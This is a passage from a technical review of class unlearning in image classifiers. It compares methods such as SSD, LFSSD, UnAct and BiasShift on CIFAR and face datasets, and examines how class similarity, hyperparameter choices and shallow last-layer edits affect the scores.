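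Zhao and colleagues built forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high entanglement. They ranked all training images by distance from the overall average, used the 3,000 most distant as the low set, and took the medium and high sets from further down the ranking. On CIFAR-10, the average entanglement scores were about 310, 1,077 and 1,612.

They graded the unlearned models with a measure called tug-of-war:

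ToW = (1 − d_f) × (1 − d_r) × (1 − d_t)

Each d is the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained model, on the forget images, the retained training images and the test images respectively. A ToW of 1 means the two models have the same accuracy on all three sets. The table gives some of the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. NegGrad+ trains the model to do worse on the forget images while continuing to train it on the retained ones. SalUn is a form of relabelling that changes only the weights most relevant to the forget images.

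| Method | Low entanglement | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.944 | 0.928 | 0.759 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.952 | 0.923 | 0.908 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.941 | 0.920 | 0.800 |
| SalUn | 0.783 | 0.656 | 0.618 |
| Random relabelling | 0.767 | 0.663 | 0.443 |

Every method did worse on the high set than on the low one, and Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They tuned each method for the best ToW in these experiments, so poor settings probably don't explain the gap.

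The first row shows that the score also fell, from 0.944 on the low set to 0.759 on the high set, for a model that had unlearned nothing, so the retrained model differed more from the original on the high set. The reason is probably memorisation. An image's memorisation score is the probability that a model labels it correctly when it is in the training data, minus the probability when it is not. The average memorisation score was 0.084 in the low set and 0.390 in the high set. The model therefore also had more to forget about the more entangled images, and the experiment does not separate the effect of entanglement from that of memorisation.

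Random relabelling gives better evidence for the role of entanglement. Its ToW was 0.177 below that of doing nothing on the low set and 0.316 below it on the high set. Memorisation can't easily explain this, because Zhao and colleagues found in a separate experiment that relabelling methods do better on highly memorised images. They suggest that training the model to give a forget image a wrong label also pushes nearby retained images towards that label. The girl and woman example showed the same damage to neighbours from a different kind of edit. Fine-tuning, which never trains on a wrong label, lost only 0.044 between the low and high sets. SalUn fits this explanation less well, because its shortfall against doing nothing was largest on the medium set.

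A highly entangled forget set is not hard for every method, though. When Zhao and colleagues selected images by memorisation, the least memorised set had an entanglement score of about 21,134, roughly 13 times that of the "high" set. Several methods and the original model still came close to the retrained model on it. A retrained model can label such typical images correctly from the remaining data, so there is little to remove. Relabelling did badly here as well, because it drove accuracy on the forget images far below the retrained model's.

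There is also some doubt about how different the CIFAR-100 sets were. To check the entanglement score, Zhao and colleagues calculated the maximum mean discrepancy, a second measure of the distance between the forget and retained features. It fell by almost half from the low-entanglement set to the high-entanglement set on CIFAR-10, but by less than 0.1% on CIFAR-100.

The main limitation for class unlearning is that Zhao and colleagues chose the forget images by their distance from the average, regardless of class, so other images of the same classes remain in the training data. The closest retained neighbour of a forgotten cat is probably another cat, which the model should still label correctly. When the whole cat class is forgotten, no cats are retained, and the neighbours at risk are dogs. The entanglement score could also compare "cat" with "dog", but these results don't include that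 comparison.

### Similar photographs in MUFAC

*LoTUS* (Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues, 2025) offers similarity as an explanation for poor results on real faces. The LoTUS method makes a model less certain about the forget images until its accuracy on them matches its accuracy on unseen images. In their main experiments, the researchers removed individual images rather than classes. One of their datasets was MUFAC, where the model predicts age groups.

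They first cleaned MUFAC, because some photographs appeared in both the forget set and the retain set under different file names. The cleaned version has 5,513 retain images and 1,062 forget images, so exact copies do not explain the results that follow.

Their main evidence that MUFAC is harder is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the unlearned model's predicted probabilities for the forget images are from the retrained model's. It is 0 when the two agree completely. With a ResNet-18, all nine methods had a higher divergence on MUFAC than on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet. The divergence for LoTUS, multiplied by 10,000, was 6.90 on MUFAC, 1.67 on CIFAR-100 and 0.62 on Tiny-ImageNet.

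To find out why, Spartalis and colleagues measured the similarity of forget and retained images by the difference between their hashes, short codes calculated from the pixels of each picture. The two sets were much more alike by this measure in MUFAC than in the other datasets, and the researchers concluded that this similarity makes unlearning harder.

Hashes are a weak basis for that conclusion. Two faces photographed from the front, at the same size and against a plain background, can have similar hashes even if a classifier easily tells them apart. Any split of a face dataset would also look more uniform than a split of CIFAR-100, which includes rockets, mushrooms and seas. Spartalis and colleagues did not vary the similarity within MUFAC, so the comparison rests on a few datasets that differ in many other ways. MUFAC has about 6,600 training images after cleaning, while CIFAR-100 has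 50,000. Its age groups are uneven in size, and about 16% of its images had to be unlearned, compared with 10% for the other two datasets.

Whether MUFAC is harder depends on the score. Spartalis and colleagues also average the gap to the retrained model over four measures: accuracy on the forget, retained and test images, and the result of a membership inference attack. By this score, eight of the nine methods came closer to the retrained ResNet-18 on MUFAC than on CIFAR-100. The average gap for fine-tuning, for example, was 0.1525 on MUFAC and 0.3600 on CIFAR-100.

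The divergence also depends on the network. With a Vision Transformer, LoTUS had a divergence of only 0.05 on the same MUFAC photographs, measured on the same scale. Overfitting is a likely reason for the difference. The retrained ResNet-18 labelled 89% of its training images correctly but only 56% of the test images, whereas the Vision Transformer labelled 66% of the training images and 65% of the test images correctly. A network that memorises its training images has more to forget, even if the images are similar. All nine methods still had a higher divergence on MUFAC than on CIFAR-100 with the transformer, but the uneven age groups could explain that just as well as the similarity of the faces.

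## The view that settings, not similarity, explain the differences

Every unlearning method has settings to choose, such as a learning rate or a threshold. A setting that works on CIFAR-10 may fail on CIFAR-100 or on faces, even if the classes in each dataset are equally similar. Some of the apparent effect of similar classes may therefore come from researchers reusing one dataset's settings on another. The evidence is most detailed for SSD, because in October 2026 Muizz and colleagues published its results for 90 combinations of settings on each of the three CIFAR datasets.

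### How SSD selects and shrinks weights

SSD gives each weight two importance scores: I_f for the forget set and I_D for the whole training set. Both are Fisher information, which Foster and colleagues calculate from gradients. For one image, they take the derivative of the log-probability of the correct label with respect to the weight, and square it. The average of these squares over a set of images is the weight's importance for that set. The edit has three steps:

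1. Calculate I_D for every weight. This takes the whole training set, but only once, so the model's owner can store the scores and discard the images.
2. When a request arrives, calculate I_f from the forget images, and select every weight for which I_f > αI_D.
3. Multiply each selected weight by β = min(λI_D / I_f, 1).

The selection threshold α determines how specialised a weight must be before SSD changes it, and the dampening constant λ determines how strongly SSD then shrinks it. SSD multiplies each selected weight by a factor β, which is smaller for more specialised weights and is capped at 1 so that a large λ cannot make weights grow.

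Foster and colleagues considered setting the selected weights to zero instead, but that would treat a weight just above the threshold the same as one far above it. Protecting the retained classes would then require a high α, which would leave too few weights selected for the model to forget the class.

The ResNet-18 experiments all used α = 10 and λ = 1 on CIFAR, and α = 50 and λ = 0.1 on the Pins faces. At the threshold, I_f equals αI_D, so β is λ/α, which is 0.1 with the CIFAR settings and 0.002 with the face settings. A weight 20 times as important to the forget set as to the training set shrinks to 5% of its size with the CIFAR settings but stays unchanged with the face settings. If the ratio is 60, the weight shrinks to 1.7% and 0.17% of its size, respectively.

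Foster and colleagues attributed the face settings to the similarity between faces. They found their CIFAR settings with 50 trials of an automatic search over α from 0.1 to 100 and λ from 0.1 to 5. They ran the search only for "rocket" and "vehicles 2", not for faces, and gave no results for faces with α = 10.

### A limit set by the size of the forget class

SSD compares the forget class with a training set that includes it, which limits how large the ratio I_f / I_D can be. This limit is an inference from SSD's formulas, not a result from either paper.

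Let p be the forget share, and let I_r be a weight's average importance over the retained images. If importance is a plain average over images, then

I_D = p × I_f + (1 − p) × I_r ≥ p × I_f

because I_r cannot be negative. Dividing by p × I_D gives I_f / I_D ≤ 1/p. SSD selects a weight only if this ratio is above α, so it selects nothing at all once α reaches 1/p. The limit is 10 on CIFAR-10, 20 on CIFAR-20 and 100 on CIFAR-100. With classes of equal size, it is simply the number of classes.

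The same α therefore has a different effect on each dataset. If a weight matters equally to m of K equally sized classes, including the forget class, and not at all to the others, its ratio is K/m. With α = 10, SSD would select the weight on CIFAR-100 if it mattered to fewer than ten classes and on CIFAR-20 if it mattered only to the forget class, but would never select it on CIFAR-10.

The limit exists because Foster and colleagues compared I_f with I_D instead of I_r to save time. Using I_r would not limit the ratio, but I_r changes with every request. They reasoned that I_D and I_r are nearly identical when the forget set is small. That is true for most weights but not for the most specialised ones. If no retained image uses a weight, its I_r is zero, but its I_D is still p × I_f.

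Muizz and colleagues' results fit the limit closely. The table shows the gap to retraining on a ResNet-18, averaged over five forget classes, when SSD calculated importance in batches of 256 images. λ was 1 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-20 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

| α | CIFAR-10 (limit 10) | CIFAR-20 (limit 20) | CIFAR-100 (limit 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.06 | 12.05 | 75.42 |
| 6 | 8.53 | 1.64 | 53.62 |
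| 8 | 0.29 | 0.83 | 33.43 |
| 10 | 93.49 | 0.45 | 24.32 |
| 15 | 93.70 | 5.16 | 11.16 |
| 20 | 93.71 | 88.79 | 8.09 |
| 50 | 93.72 | 89.50 | 0.75 |
| Unedited model | 93.72 | 89.50 | 81.39 |

On CIFAR-10, the gap jumps from 0.29 at α = 8 to 93.49 at α = 10, almost the same as the unedited model's gap. On CIFAR-20, the jump comes between α = 15 and α = 20. CIFAR-100 has no jump because none of the α values tested came near 100. The large gaps at the top of the table have the opposite cause, a low α, which lets SSD shrink many weights that the retained classes need.

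Foster and colleagues could not have seen the jump on CIFAR-10, because they removed only 100 random images from that dataset. This forget share of 0.2% puts the limit at 500. Anyone who applies their published α of 10 to a whole CIFAR-10 class will find that SSD does almost nothing, and could easily blame the classes rather than the setting.

The limit is only approximate in practice because SSD processes images in batches and averages the gradients in each batch before squaring. Suppose only the forget class uses a certain weight on CIFAR-10, and every forget image gives that weight a gradient of 1. A batch of forget images has a mean gradient of 1, which squares to 1. About one-tenth of a batch from the whole training set consists of forget images, so its mean is 0.1, which squares to 0.01. The ratio is then 100 instead of 10. If the gradients have random signs, they partly cancel in both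 kinds of batch, and the ratio returns to about 10. At α = 12 on CIFAR-10, the gap was within 0.02 points of the unedited model's with batches of 64, 256 and 512, so batching did not raise the ratio far above the limit there.

In a second experiment, which also tests the limit, Muizz and colleagues removed several classes in a single request with the settings that had worked for one class. Two classes of CIFAR-10 make up 20% of the training data, so the limit falls to 5, which is below SSD's α of 8. The table gives the limit, then the gap to retraining.

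| Dataset and α | 1 class | 2 classes | 3 classes | 5 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, α = 8 | 10: 0.00 | 5: 94.80 | 3.3: 93.67 | 2: 94.54 |
| CIFAR-20, α = 15 | 20: 0.43 | 10: 86.83 | 6.7: 88.74 | 4: 89.97 |
| CIFAR-100, α = 50 | 100: 0.72 | 50: 46.24 | 33: 77.98 | 20: 81.29 |

SSD worked wherever α was below the limit and failed wherever it was above. The one case exactly at the limit, two classes of CIFAR-100, gave an intermediate result. With five classes, SSD left the models' forget accuracies unchanged at 93.3%, 89.0% and 81.0%. UnAct, the method that Muizz and colleagues propose, has no such limit but also failed on this task, with gaps of 84.76, 60.51 and 43.66 for five classes. Removing several classes at once must therefore be difficult for other reasons too.

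### Carrying settings from one dataset to another

Muizz and colleagues chose the settings with the smallest average gap over five forget classes. SSD's best α was 8 on CIFAR-10, 15 on CIFAR-20 and 50 on CIFAR-100, or 80%, 75% and 50% of the limit. Most of this sixfold increase therefore follows the fall in the forget share. The best value on CIFAR-100 may be higher than 50, the largest α they tried, because the gap was still shrinking there.

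They ran the same comparison for a variant of SSD that needs no labels. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024), in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, introduced this variant as Loss-Free SSD, or LFSSD. It keeps SSD's selection rule and the factor β, but measures importance differently:

importance = (1/N) × Σ |∂‖f(x)‖² / ∂θ|

Here f(x) is the list of outputs for an image x, ‖f(x)‖² is the sum of their squares, θ is the weight, and the sum runs over N images. A weight is important if a small change to it would change the size of the outputs, regardless of the correct label. This score is also an average that cannot be negative, so the 1/p limit applies to LFSSD too.

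Foster and colleagues tested LFSSD's sensitivity by removing "rocket" from CIFAR-100 with λ = 1. At α = 1, retain accuracy fell to 16.87%. At 5, 10 and 25, the model forgot rockets completely, and its retain accuracy was 74.72%, 75.67% and 76.10%. At 50, it still recognised 71.88% of rockets, down from 80.90% before the edit. LFSSD was therefore fairly insensitive to α on this one class, working across a fivefold range. The range that works varies between datasets, however. Muizz and colleagues found the best α to be 6 on CIFAR-10, 10 on CIFAR-20 and 30 on CIFAR-100.

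UnAct scores each of the 512 channels that feed the final layer of a ResNet-18 by the channel's average activation on the forget images, rather than by an importance ratio. It then picks a fixed percentage of channels with the highest scores and multiplies the weights leading into and out of them by a constant between 0 and 1. After each round it scores the edited model again, for up to 20 rounds. Picking the top 1% always means six channels per round, regardless of the forget share or the number of forget images.

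Muizz and colleagues tested how well settings carry over by taking the settings with the smallest average gap on two datasets and applying them to the third. The table compares the resulting gaps with those from settings chosen on the third dataset itself. The last row for each method uses a single setting for all three datasets.

| Method | Source of the settings | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-20 | CIFAR-100 |
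|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Same dataset | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| SSD | Other two datasets | 31.23 | 0.54 | 32.42 |
| SSD | One setting for all | 2.99 | 0.54 | 12.29 |
| LFSSD | Same dataset | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| LFSSD | Other two datasets | 93.72 | 0.45 | 20.58 |
| LFSSD | One setting for all | 3.84 | 0.45 | 3.81 |
| UnAct | Same dataset | 0.08 | 0.80 | 1.14 |
| UnAct | Other two datasets | 1.37 | 0.82 | 3.46 |
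| UnAct | One setting for all | 0.08 | 0.82 | 3.46 |

With transferred settings, LFSSD's gap on CIFAR-10 was 93.72, the same as the unedited model's. With settings from CIFAR-10 itself, LFSSD came within 0.11 points of retraining. Someone who saw only the transferred result might conclude that CIFAR-10 classes are very hard to remove. Both methods did well on CIFAR-20, whose forget share lies between those of the other two datasets.

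SSD's failure on CIFAR-10 may come from the batch size. Its gap of 31.23 matches the gap in the full results for α = 8 with batches of 64 images, but α = 8 is the best setting of α on CIFAR-10 with batches of 256.

UnAct's settings carry over better, but they still need tuning. On CIFAR-10, weakening the top 1% of channels for 10 rounds left a gap of 52.65, while 20 rounds reduced it to 0.08. On CIFAR-100, weakening the top 10% for one round left a gap of 1.14, while 20 rounds left a gap of 47.96.

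Muizz and colleagues link some of the difference to the number of classes that share the 512 channels. They picked the quarter of channels that responded most to the forget class. On CIFAR-10, these channels carried 83.7% of the activation from forget images and 19.1% of the activation from retained images. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 64.0% and 25.2%. So a channel that is active for one class is more likely to be active for others when there are 100 classes. This could happen even if no two classes looked especially alike.

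### Baby and lamp

Changing one setting can remove nearly all the damage that similarity seems to cause. In 2023, Foster and colleagues used SSD to remove the class "baby" from a ResNet-18. The other four classes in "people" are close neighbours of "baby", and with α = 10, retain accuracy fell from 76.38% to 44.05%. With α = 20 and the same neighbours, retain accuracy was 72.98%, almost the same as the retrained model's 73.10%, and forget accuracy was still zero.

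Unlearning "lamp" failed in the opposite way, and only on the Vision Transformer, which still recognised 36.89% of the lamps. On the ResNet-18, SSD removed "lamp" and lowered retain accuracy by only 0.31 points.

Muizz and colleagues repeated both removals on their own ResNet-18. They had chosen their settings on other classes, so the last column of the table shows whether those settings also work on these. All figures are retain accuracies in per cent.

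| Class | Retrained | α = 10, λ = 1, batches of 64 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 | α = 50, λ = 0.5, batches of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby | 77.79 | 72.8 | 6.1 | 2.0 | 77.28 |
| Lamp | 77.37 | 73.8 | 54.9 | 34.2 | 77.32 |

With the published α and λ, batch size determined whether the model lost five points or nearly all its accuracy on the other 99 classes. Larger batches probably push more weights over the threshold. Gradients of random sign cancel more completely in a large batch, which leaves mainly the part the forget images have in common, and that part gives the higher ratio. But larger batches did less damage for "household electrical devices" on CIFAR-20, where retain accuracy was 80.3% with batches of 64 and about 85.7% with the larger ones.

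The class matters as well. With the published settings, "baby" did worse than "lamp" at every batch size, despite the same dataset, network and forget share. Similarity may therefore make a bad setting more harmful. With the better settings, the gap for "baby" was 0.51 points, the same as SSD's average over the five main forget classes (bear, chair, mushroom, rocket and tank). Even with a gap that small, there could still be a serious loss for one neighbour.

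### Learning rates

Methods that train the model further depend on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Zhou and colleagues ran each such method, including their own, DELETE, and those they compared it with, for 20 passes over the forget images and searched for its best learning rate between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻².

DELETE trains the model on the forget images. The target is the original model's probabilities, with the forget class set to zero and the rest rescaled to sum to 100%. If the forget class is "girl" and the original model gave an image 90% for "girl", 8% for "woman" and 2% for "boy", the target is 80% for "woman" and 20% for "boy". Random relabelling would put 100% on a random wrong class. Zhou and colleagues argue that random relabelling gives no guidance for the other probabilities and so disturbs the retained classes.

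They also kept the learning rate fixed while increasing the number of forget classes in CIFAR-100. DELETE still forgot the classes and kept its retain accuracy, but every other method got worse on one or both measures. They point out that such methods need a new learning rate whenever the number of forget classes changes.

The number of images per class helps explain the differences. With batches of 128 images, one pass over the 500 images in a CIFAR-100 class takes four updates, so 20 passes take 80. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images, so 20 passes take 800 updates. With the same learning rate and number of passes, the model's weights can therefore change much more on CIFAR-10, whatever the classes look like.

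Tuning does not remove every difference between datasets, though. Learn to Unlearn, which uses an adversarial attack on the original model to choose replacement labels, ranked third on CIFAR-10 among the methods that use no retained images, but last on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, its retain accuracy fell by only about five points, and it still recognised 8.6% of the forget class. On Tiny-ImageNet, it forgot the class completely, but retain accuracy fell from 64.15% to 50.73%. Zhou and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each method, so a rate copied from another dataset is unlikely to be the cause.

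### How researchers choose the settings

Muizz and colleagues chose their ResNet-18 settings on the same test images they used for the final results, so the best of 90 or 100 combinations will owe part of its score to luck. On CIFAR-100, a retain accuracy of 77% measured on 9,900 test images has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Even on shared test images, the difference between SSD's gap of 0.50 and LFSSD's 0.38 is too small to mean much, but luck cannot account for the difference between 0.75 at α = 50 and 24.32 at α = 10. The comparison between methods is also reasonably fair, because they tried about the same number of combinations for each.

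Choosing settings on one class is riskier. For the Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, Muizz and colleagues chose UnAct's settings using only "cat". The average gap was 11.49 points over all five forget classes and 13.60 over the other four, which implies a gap of about 3 for "cat". Judged on the tuning class alone, the method would therefore look much better than it does on the other classes. Foster and colleagues took the same kind of risk when they searched for settings only on "rocket" and "vehicles 2" and then used them on "baby".

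Muizz and colleagues used one random seed for all their experiments, so the best α may be specific to one trained model. Foster and colleagues report a standard deviation of zero for most SSD results because SSD makes the same edit every time it runs on the same model. That figure doesn't include variation between trained models.

That variation may be large, because the two groups got very different results from the same network and dataset. With α = 10, Foster and colleagues removed rocket, mushroom, sea and lamp from CIFAR-100 and lost less than three points of retain accuracy each time. At the same α, Muizz and colleagues' average gap ranged from 5.89 to 54.21 points, depending on the batch size. Foster and colleagues trained their models with the Adam optimiser and stopped early, while Muizz and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent for 100 passes. Either the training or the batch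 size could have shifted the best α.

Choosing settings by the gap to retraining also requires a retrained model, which a company would not have. Muizz and colleagues tried a simpler rule that considers only settings with a forget accuracy of zero and chooses the one with the highest retain accuracy. It picked the same settings as the gap rule in eight of nine cases. The two rules can disagree when the retrained model is a poor reference. In LFSSD's results for "rocket", the smallest gap to the retrained model's 72.83% is at α = 5, while the simpler rule would choose α = 25.

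Settings can also be tuned on training images. Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023), in *Deep Unlearning*, find the main directions of the network's activations for the forget class and for the retained classes. They remove from the forget directions whatever these share with the retained directions, then edit the network's weights to suppress what remains. Two settings control how much each direction counts. For every unlearning request, the algorithm tries all pairs of values from two short lists, scores each edited model on small subsets of the training images, and keeps the best. The settings can therefore differ between forget classes, and they are chosen without using the test images.

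### What the forget share leaves unexplained

The forget share cannot explain why Foster and colleagues used α = 10 on CIFAR-100 and 50 on faces, because it is almost the same in the two datasets, which gives limits of 100 and about 105. The limit also gives no reason to lower λ from 1 to 0.1.

Their results do not show that similarity is the reason either. Muizz and colleagues also arrived at α = 50 on CIFAR-100, which is not a face dataset. In 2024, Foster and colleagues used LFSSD with α = 10 and λ = 1 on both CIFAR-100 and Pins. It removed all five people completely, and average retain accuracy fell only from 98.52% to 98.15%. They lowered α to 5 for whole classes of CIFAR-20, where the forget share is 5%, but used 10 for its subclasses, where it is 1%. So they changed LFSSD's settings with the forget share but not for faces. This is indirect evidence about SSD, since the two methods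 measure importance differently. A direct test would run SSD with the same range of α, λ and batch sizes on both CIFAR-100 and Pins.

Some results also vary between classes of one dataset under one setting. Muizz and colleagues removed five CIFAR-10 classes from a Vision Transformer with SSD's best overall setting, and the gaps ranged from 1.8 points for "bird" to 88.5 for "ship". Removing "ship" left the model classifying only 9.6% of the retained images correctly. After "aeroplane" was removed, the model still recognised 43.2% of the aeroplanes. Each class makes up 10% of the data, so the forget share cannot explain these opposite failures. A simple explanation based on similarity doesn't fit well either, because "cat" and "dog", the obvious pair of similar classes, had gaps of 25.8 and 9.1 points.

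Poor settings also cannot easily explain the results of Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues. They tuned each method for their experiment, and every method still did worse on the more entangled forget images.

The number of available images matters too, and face datasets often have few per person. Muizz and colleagues gave SSD only part of the forget class and changed nothing else. With 500 of the 5,000 images of a CIFAR-10 class, the gap was 51.39 at the usual α of 8 and 8.91 after they retuned α. A dataset with fewer images per class may therefore need a different α even if its classes are no more alike. With only five images, no α between 5 and 50 worked. SSD's best gaps were 87.47 on CIFAR-10, 64.62 on CIFAR-20 and 46.14 on CIFAR-100, while UnAct's were 0.21, 0.77 and 1.37 with its settings unchanged.

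## The view that these tests are too easy to pass

A third explanation for the differing results is that the scores measure too little. Forget accuracy and retain accuracy depend only on the label a model outputs, and a small change to the last layer can control that label while leaving the earlier layers intact. A good score would then be weak evidence of unlearning on any dataset.

### Switching off one output

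Muizz and colleagues tested the simplest edit of this kind, a logit mask. A logit is the score a model gives a label before converting the scores to probabilities. The mask sets the forget label's logit to −10,000 for every image, so the model never predicts that label. It changes nothing else and requires no images or tuning.

The mask's gap to retraining was 0.09 points on CIFAR-10, 0.25 on CIFAR-20 and 0.33 on CIFAR-100. The smallest gaps for SSD, LFSSD or UnAct, with settings tuned on each dataset, were 0.08, 0.24 and 0.38 respectively.

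The mask does so well because it changes the label of a retained-class image only when the model had given it the forget label, which was wrong anyway. Retain accuracy therefore cannot fall, and it rises whenever the model's second choice is correct. The original model's retain accuracy differed from the retrained model's by an average of 0.44 points on CIFAR-10, 0.54 on CIFAR-20 and 0.39 on CIFAR-100. The mask closed most of that gap on CIFAR-10, where the forget class is one of only ten and accounts for a fair share of the mistakes, but little of it on CIFAR-100.

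The masked model's probabilities are the same ones Zhou and colleagues used as the training target for DELETE. A perfectly trained DELETE model would therefore give the same outputs on the forget images as the masked model, even though masking requires no training.

The mask would also remove "baby" as safely as "rocket", and it would work at any forget share. So the other two explanations, similar classes and badly chosen settings, don't make the test itself hard to pass. They cause problems only for methods that change weights that the retained classes also depend on.

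Seo, Kim and Han (2024), in *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment*, made a similar point with ordinary training. They fine-tuned only the last layer on a small sample of retained images, and forget accuracy fell to zero on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Their membership inference attack then scored 0.00, 0.01 and 0.18, against 0.37, 0.18 and 0.14 for the retrained models. They count a low score as good and conclude that both tests are easy to manipulate. But if the target is the retrained model's score, 0.00 is a poor match for 0.37. Fine-tuning also lowered retain accuracy from 72.3% to 66.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 59.1% to 41.2% on Tiny-ImageNet, so anyone who looked at all three scores would have noticed a problem. The logit mask is the stronger demonstration because it doesn't lower retain accuracy.

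### Bias in the last layer

The last layer computes the score of label k for an image x as

z_k = w_k · φ(x) + b_k

Here φ(x) stands for the image's features, w_k for the label's weights, and b_k for its bias, a number the model adds regardless of the image. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, used a method they call BiasShift to lower only the forget label's bias, by 15 on CIFAR-10, 25 on CIFAR-100 and 10 on Tiny-ImageNet. Forget accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets, and retain accuracy rose slightly, for example from 95.53% to 96.14% on CIFAR-10. On that dataset, the edit took about 0.02 seconds, while retraining took 1,972 seconds.

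They propose BiasShift as a warning, not as a method to use, because ordinary training pushes the bias the same way. For one training image, the derivative of the usual loss with respect to b_k is p_k − 1 if k is the correct label and p_k otherwise, where p_k is the model's probability for label k. Each training step moves the bias opposite to the derivative. With a learning rate of 0.1, an image of a dog to which the model gives a 20% probability of "cat" lowers the bias of "cat" by 0.02. Only images of cats raise it, so if the training data contain no cats, every step lowers it, although the steps shrink as the probability does. This happens both in fine-tuning on the retained classes and in retraining.

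An unusually low bias can give away which class the owner removed to anyone who can read the last layer. Zheng and colleagues measure this with a bias stability coefficient:

BSC = 1 / (1 + |average bias of forget labels − average bias of retained labels|)

The coefficient is 100% when the two averages are equal. A BiasShift of 15 gives a coefficient of about 1/16, or 6%. The table shows, in per cent, some of their results for removing one class from a ResNet-18. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to move away from the original's predictions on forget images and stay close to them on retained images.

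| Model | CIFAR-10 forget accuracy | CIFAR-10 BSC | CIFAR-100 forget accuracy | CIFAR-100 BSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.20 | 97.09 | 76.00 | 99.71 |
| Retrained | 0 | 86.29 | 0 | 97.62 |
| Fine-tuning | 0 | 93.29 | 3.00 | 97.51 |
| SalUn | 0 | 94.48 | 0 | 96.65 |
| SCRUB | 0 | 61.08 | 0 | 85.26 |
| SSD | 38.76 | 99.50 | 0 | 99.98 |
| BiasShift | 0 | 6.26 | 0 | 3.84 |

These figures support a weaker claim than the one Zheng and colleagues make, which is that existing methods depend to different degrees on the bias as a shortcut to forgetting. SSD removed the CIFAR-100 class completely with almost no difference between the biases. Even SCRUB's coefficient of 61.08% reflects a difference of only 0.64. Lowering a bias by 0.64 divides the odds of that label by 1.9, so an image that had a 93% probability of being a cat would still have one of about 88%. The bias may reveal which class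 was removed, but most of SCRUB's forgetting must come from other weights.

Zheng and colleagues propose two corrections. The first trains the last layer briefly on the forget images with the direction of the forget label's bias updates reversed, and then repairs it on the retained images. The second fine-tunes on the retained images and adds a penalty to the loss whenever the forget label's bias b_c drops below a chosen floor b_min:

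penalty = λ × max(0, b_min − b_c)²

Both corrections brought forget accuracy to zero on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and kept BSC near the original model's, at 97.22% and 97.01% on CIFAR-10. When the first correction was run without the reversal, to check that the reversal mattered, retain accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell slightly, from 96.70% to 95.96%, and BSC fell to 86.39%.

That lower figure is almost the same as the retrained model's 86.29%. If the aim is to match retraining, the corrected models have moved further from it. They may be better at hiding which class the owner removed, but that is a separate aim. Both corrections also freeze every layer before the last, so the features keep all the information they had about the forget class.

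### The weights around the forget class

Gao and colleagues examined the last layer's weights after unlearning one CIFAR-10 class. Late in ordinary training, the features of each class tend to gather tightly around their average, and the weights for that class's label come to point towards it, a pattern known as neural collapse. After unlearning, the weights of the retained labels still pointed towards their class averages, but the forget label's weights no longer did. The forget images could still form a compact group, even though the model never gave them their old label.

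They also prove that this is enough in an idealised case. They assume that neural collapse is perfect, the features stay fixed, and the method trains the model to increase its error on the forget class. The best weights for the forget label then point exactly opposite to its class average, while the other labels' weights shift only a little. Because the proof assumes fixed features, it cannot show that real methods leave them unchanged.

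Their experiments show how little the earlier layers need to change. When they ran each method on the last layer alone, random relabelling on CIFAR-100 gave a forget accuracy of 0.20% and a retain accuracy of 73.87%, compared with 0% and 72.33% when they ran it on the whole network. Fine-tuning only the last layer gave a forget accuracy of 0%, compared with 53.2% for the whole network.

A method can also pass without editing the last layer. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (July 2026), Habbati, Merlo and colleagues froze the last block and the last layer of a ResNet-18 and ran random relabelling on the earlier layers. Forget accuracy still fell to between 0% and 4%. But on CIFAR-100, a linear probe on the features found 92.2% of the forget class's images, almost the same as the 92.5% it found after SalUn with the late layers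 free to change.

### What a probe finds in the features

To test the features directly, Gao and colleagues discarded the last layer of each unlearned model, froze the rest, and trained a new last layer on the full training set, including the forget images. They measured the accuracy of this linear probe on forget-class test images. The table gives accuracy on the forget classes, in per cent, for one class of CIFAR-10, one class of CIFAR-100, and ten classes of CIFAR-100 that make up two whole superclasses.

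| Model | CIFAR-10, model's own labels | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-100, probe, 1 class | CIFAR-100, probe, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98 | 94.02 | 75.00 | 75.90 |
| Retrained | 0 | 77.35 | 85.20 | 60.94 |
| Random relabelling | 0 | 92.49 | 79.00 | 72.08 |
| SalUn | 0 | 92.57 | 77.80 | 72.66 |
| UNSIR | 0.48 | 85.29 | 73.60 | 67.64 |
| SCRUB | 0 | 74.79 | 72.40 | 66.92 |
| NegGrad+ | 0 | 67.09 | 67.20 | 62.32 |

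On CIFAR-10, the features after random relabelling and SalUn were almost as useful for recognising the forget class as the original features. All these methods rank equally on forget accuracy, although their probe accuracies differ by 25 points. NegGrad+'s was about ten points below the retrained model's, so the criticism that methods only hide a class doesn't apply equally to all of them.

Gao and colleagues also tried to block the shortcut. They replaced each label's weights with the average features of its class, so that the last layer's weights could no longer shift away from the features of the forget images. This lowered probe accuracy on the CIFAR-10 class after UNSIR from 85.29% to 31.16%, with almost no loss of retain accuracy, but raised the model's own forget accuracy from 0.48% to 12.91%. Random relabelling barely worked under this restriction and left a forget accuracy of 80.70%.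 By the usual scores, these models are worse than their unrestricted versions. The probe accuracy of 31.16% is also far below the retrained model's 77.35%, so UNSIR with this change removes more than retraining would.

Seo and colleagues also proposed the linear probe as a test of unlearning, and averaged their results over five runs with different forget classes. On CIFAR-100, probe accuracy on the forget class was 75.0% for the original model, 50.8% after retraining and 74.2% after tuning only the last layer. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 92.9%, 65.4% and 92.9%. The retrained model and the model with the tuned last layer both had a forget accuracy of zero on both datasets, but the latter still had the original model's features.

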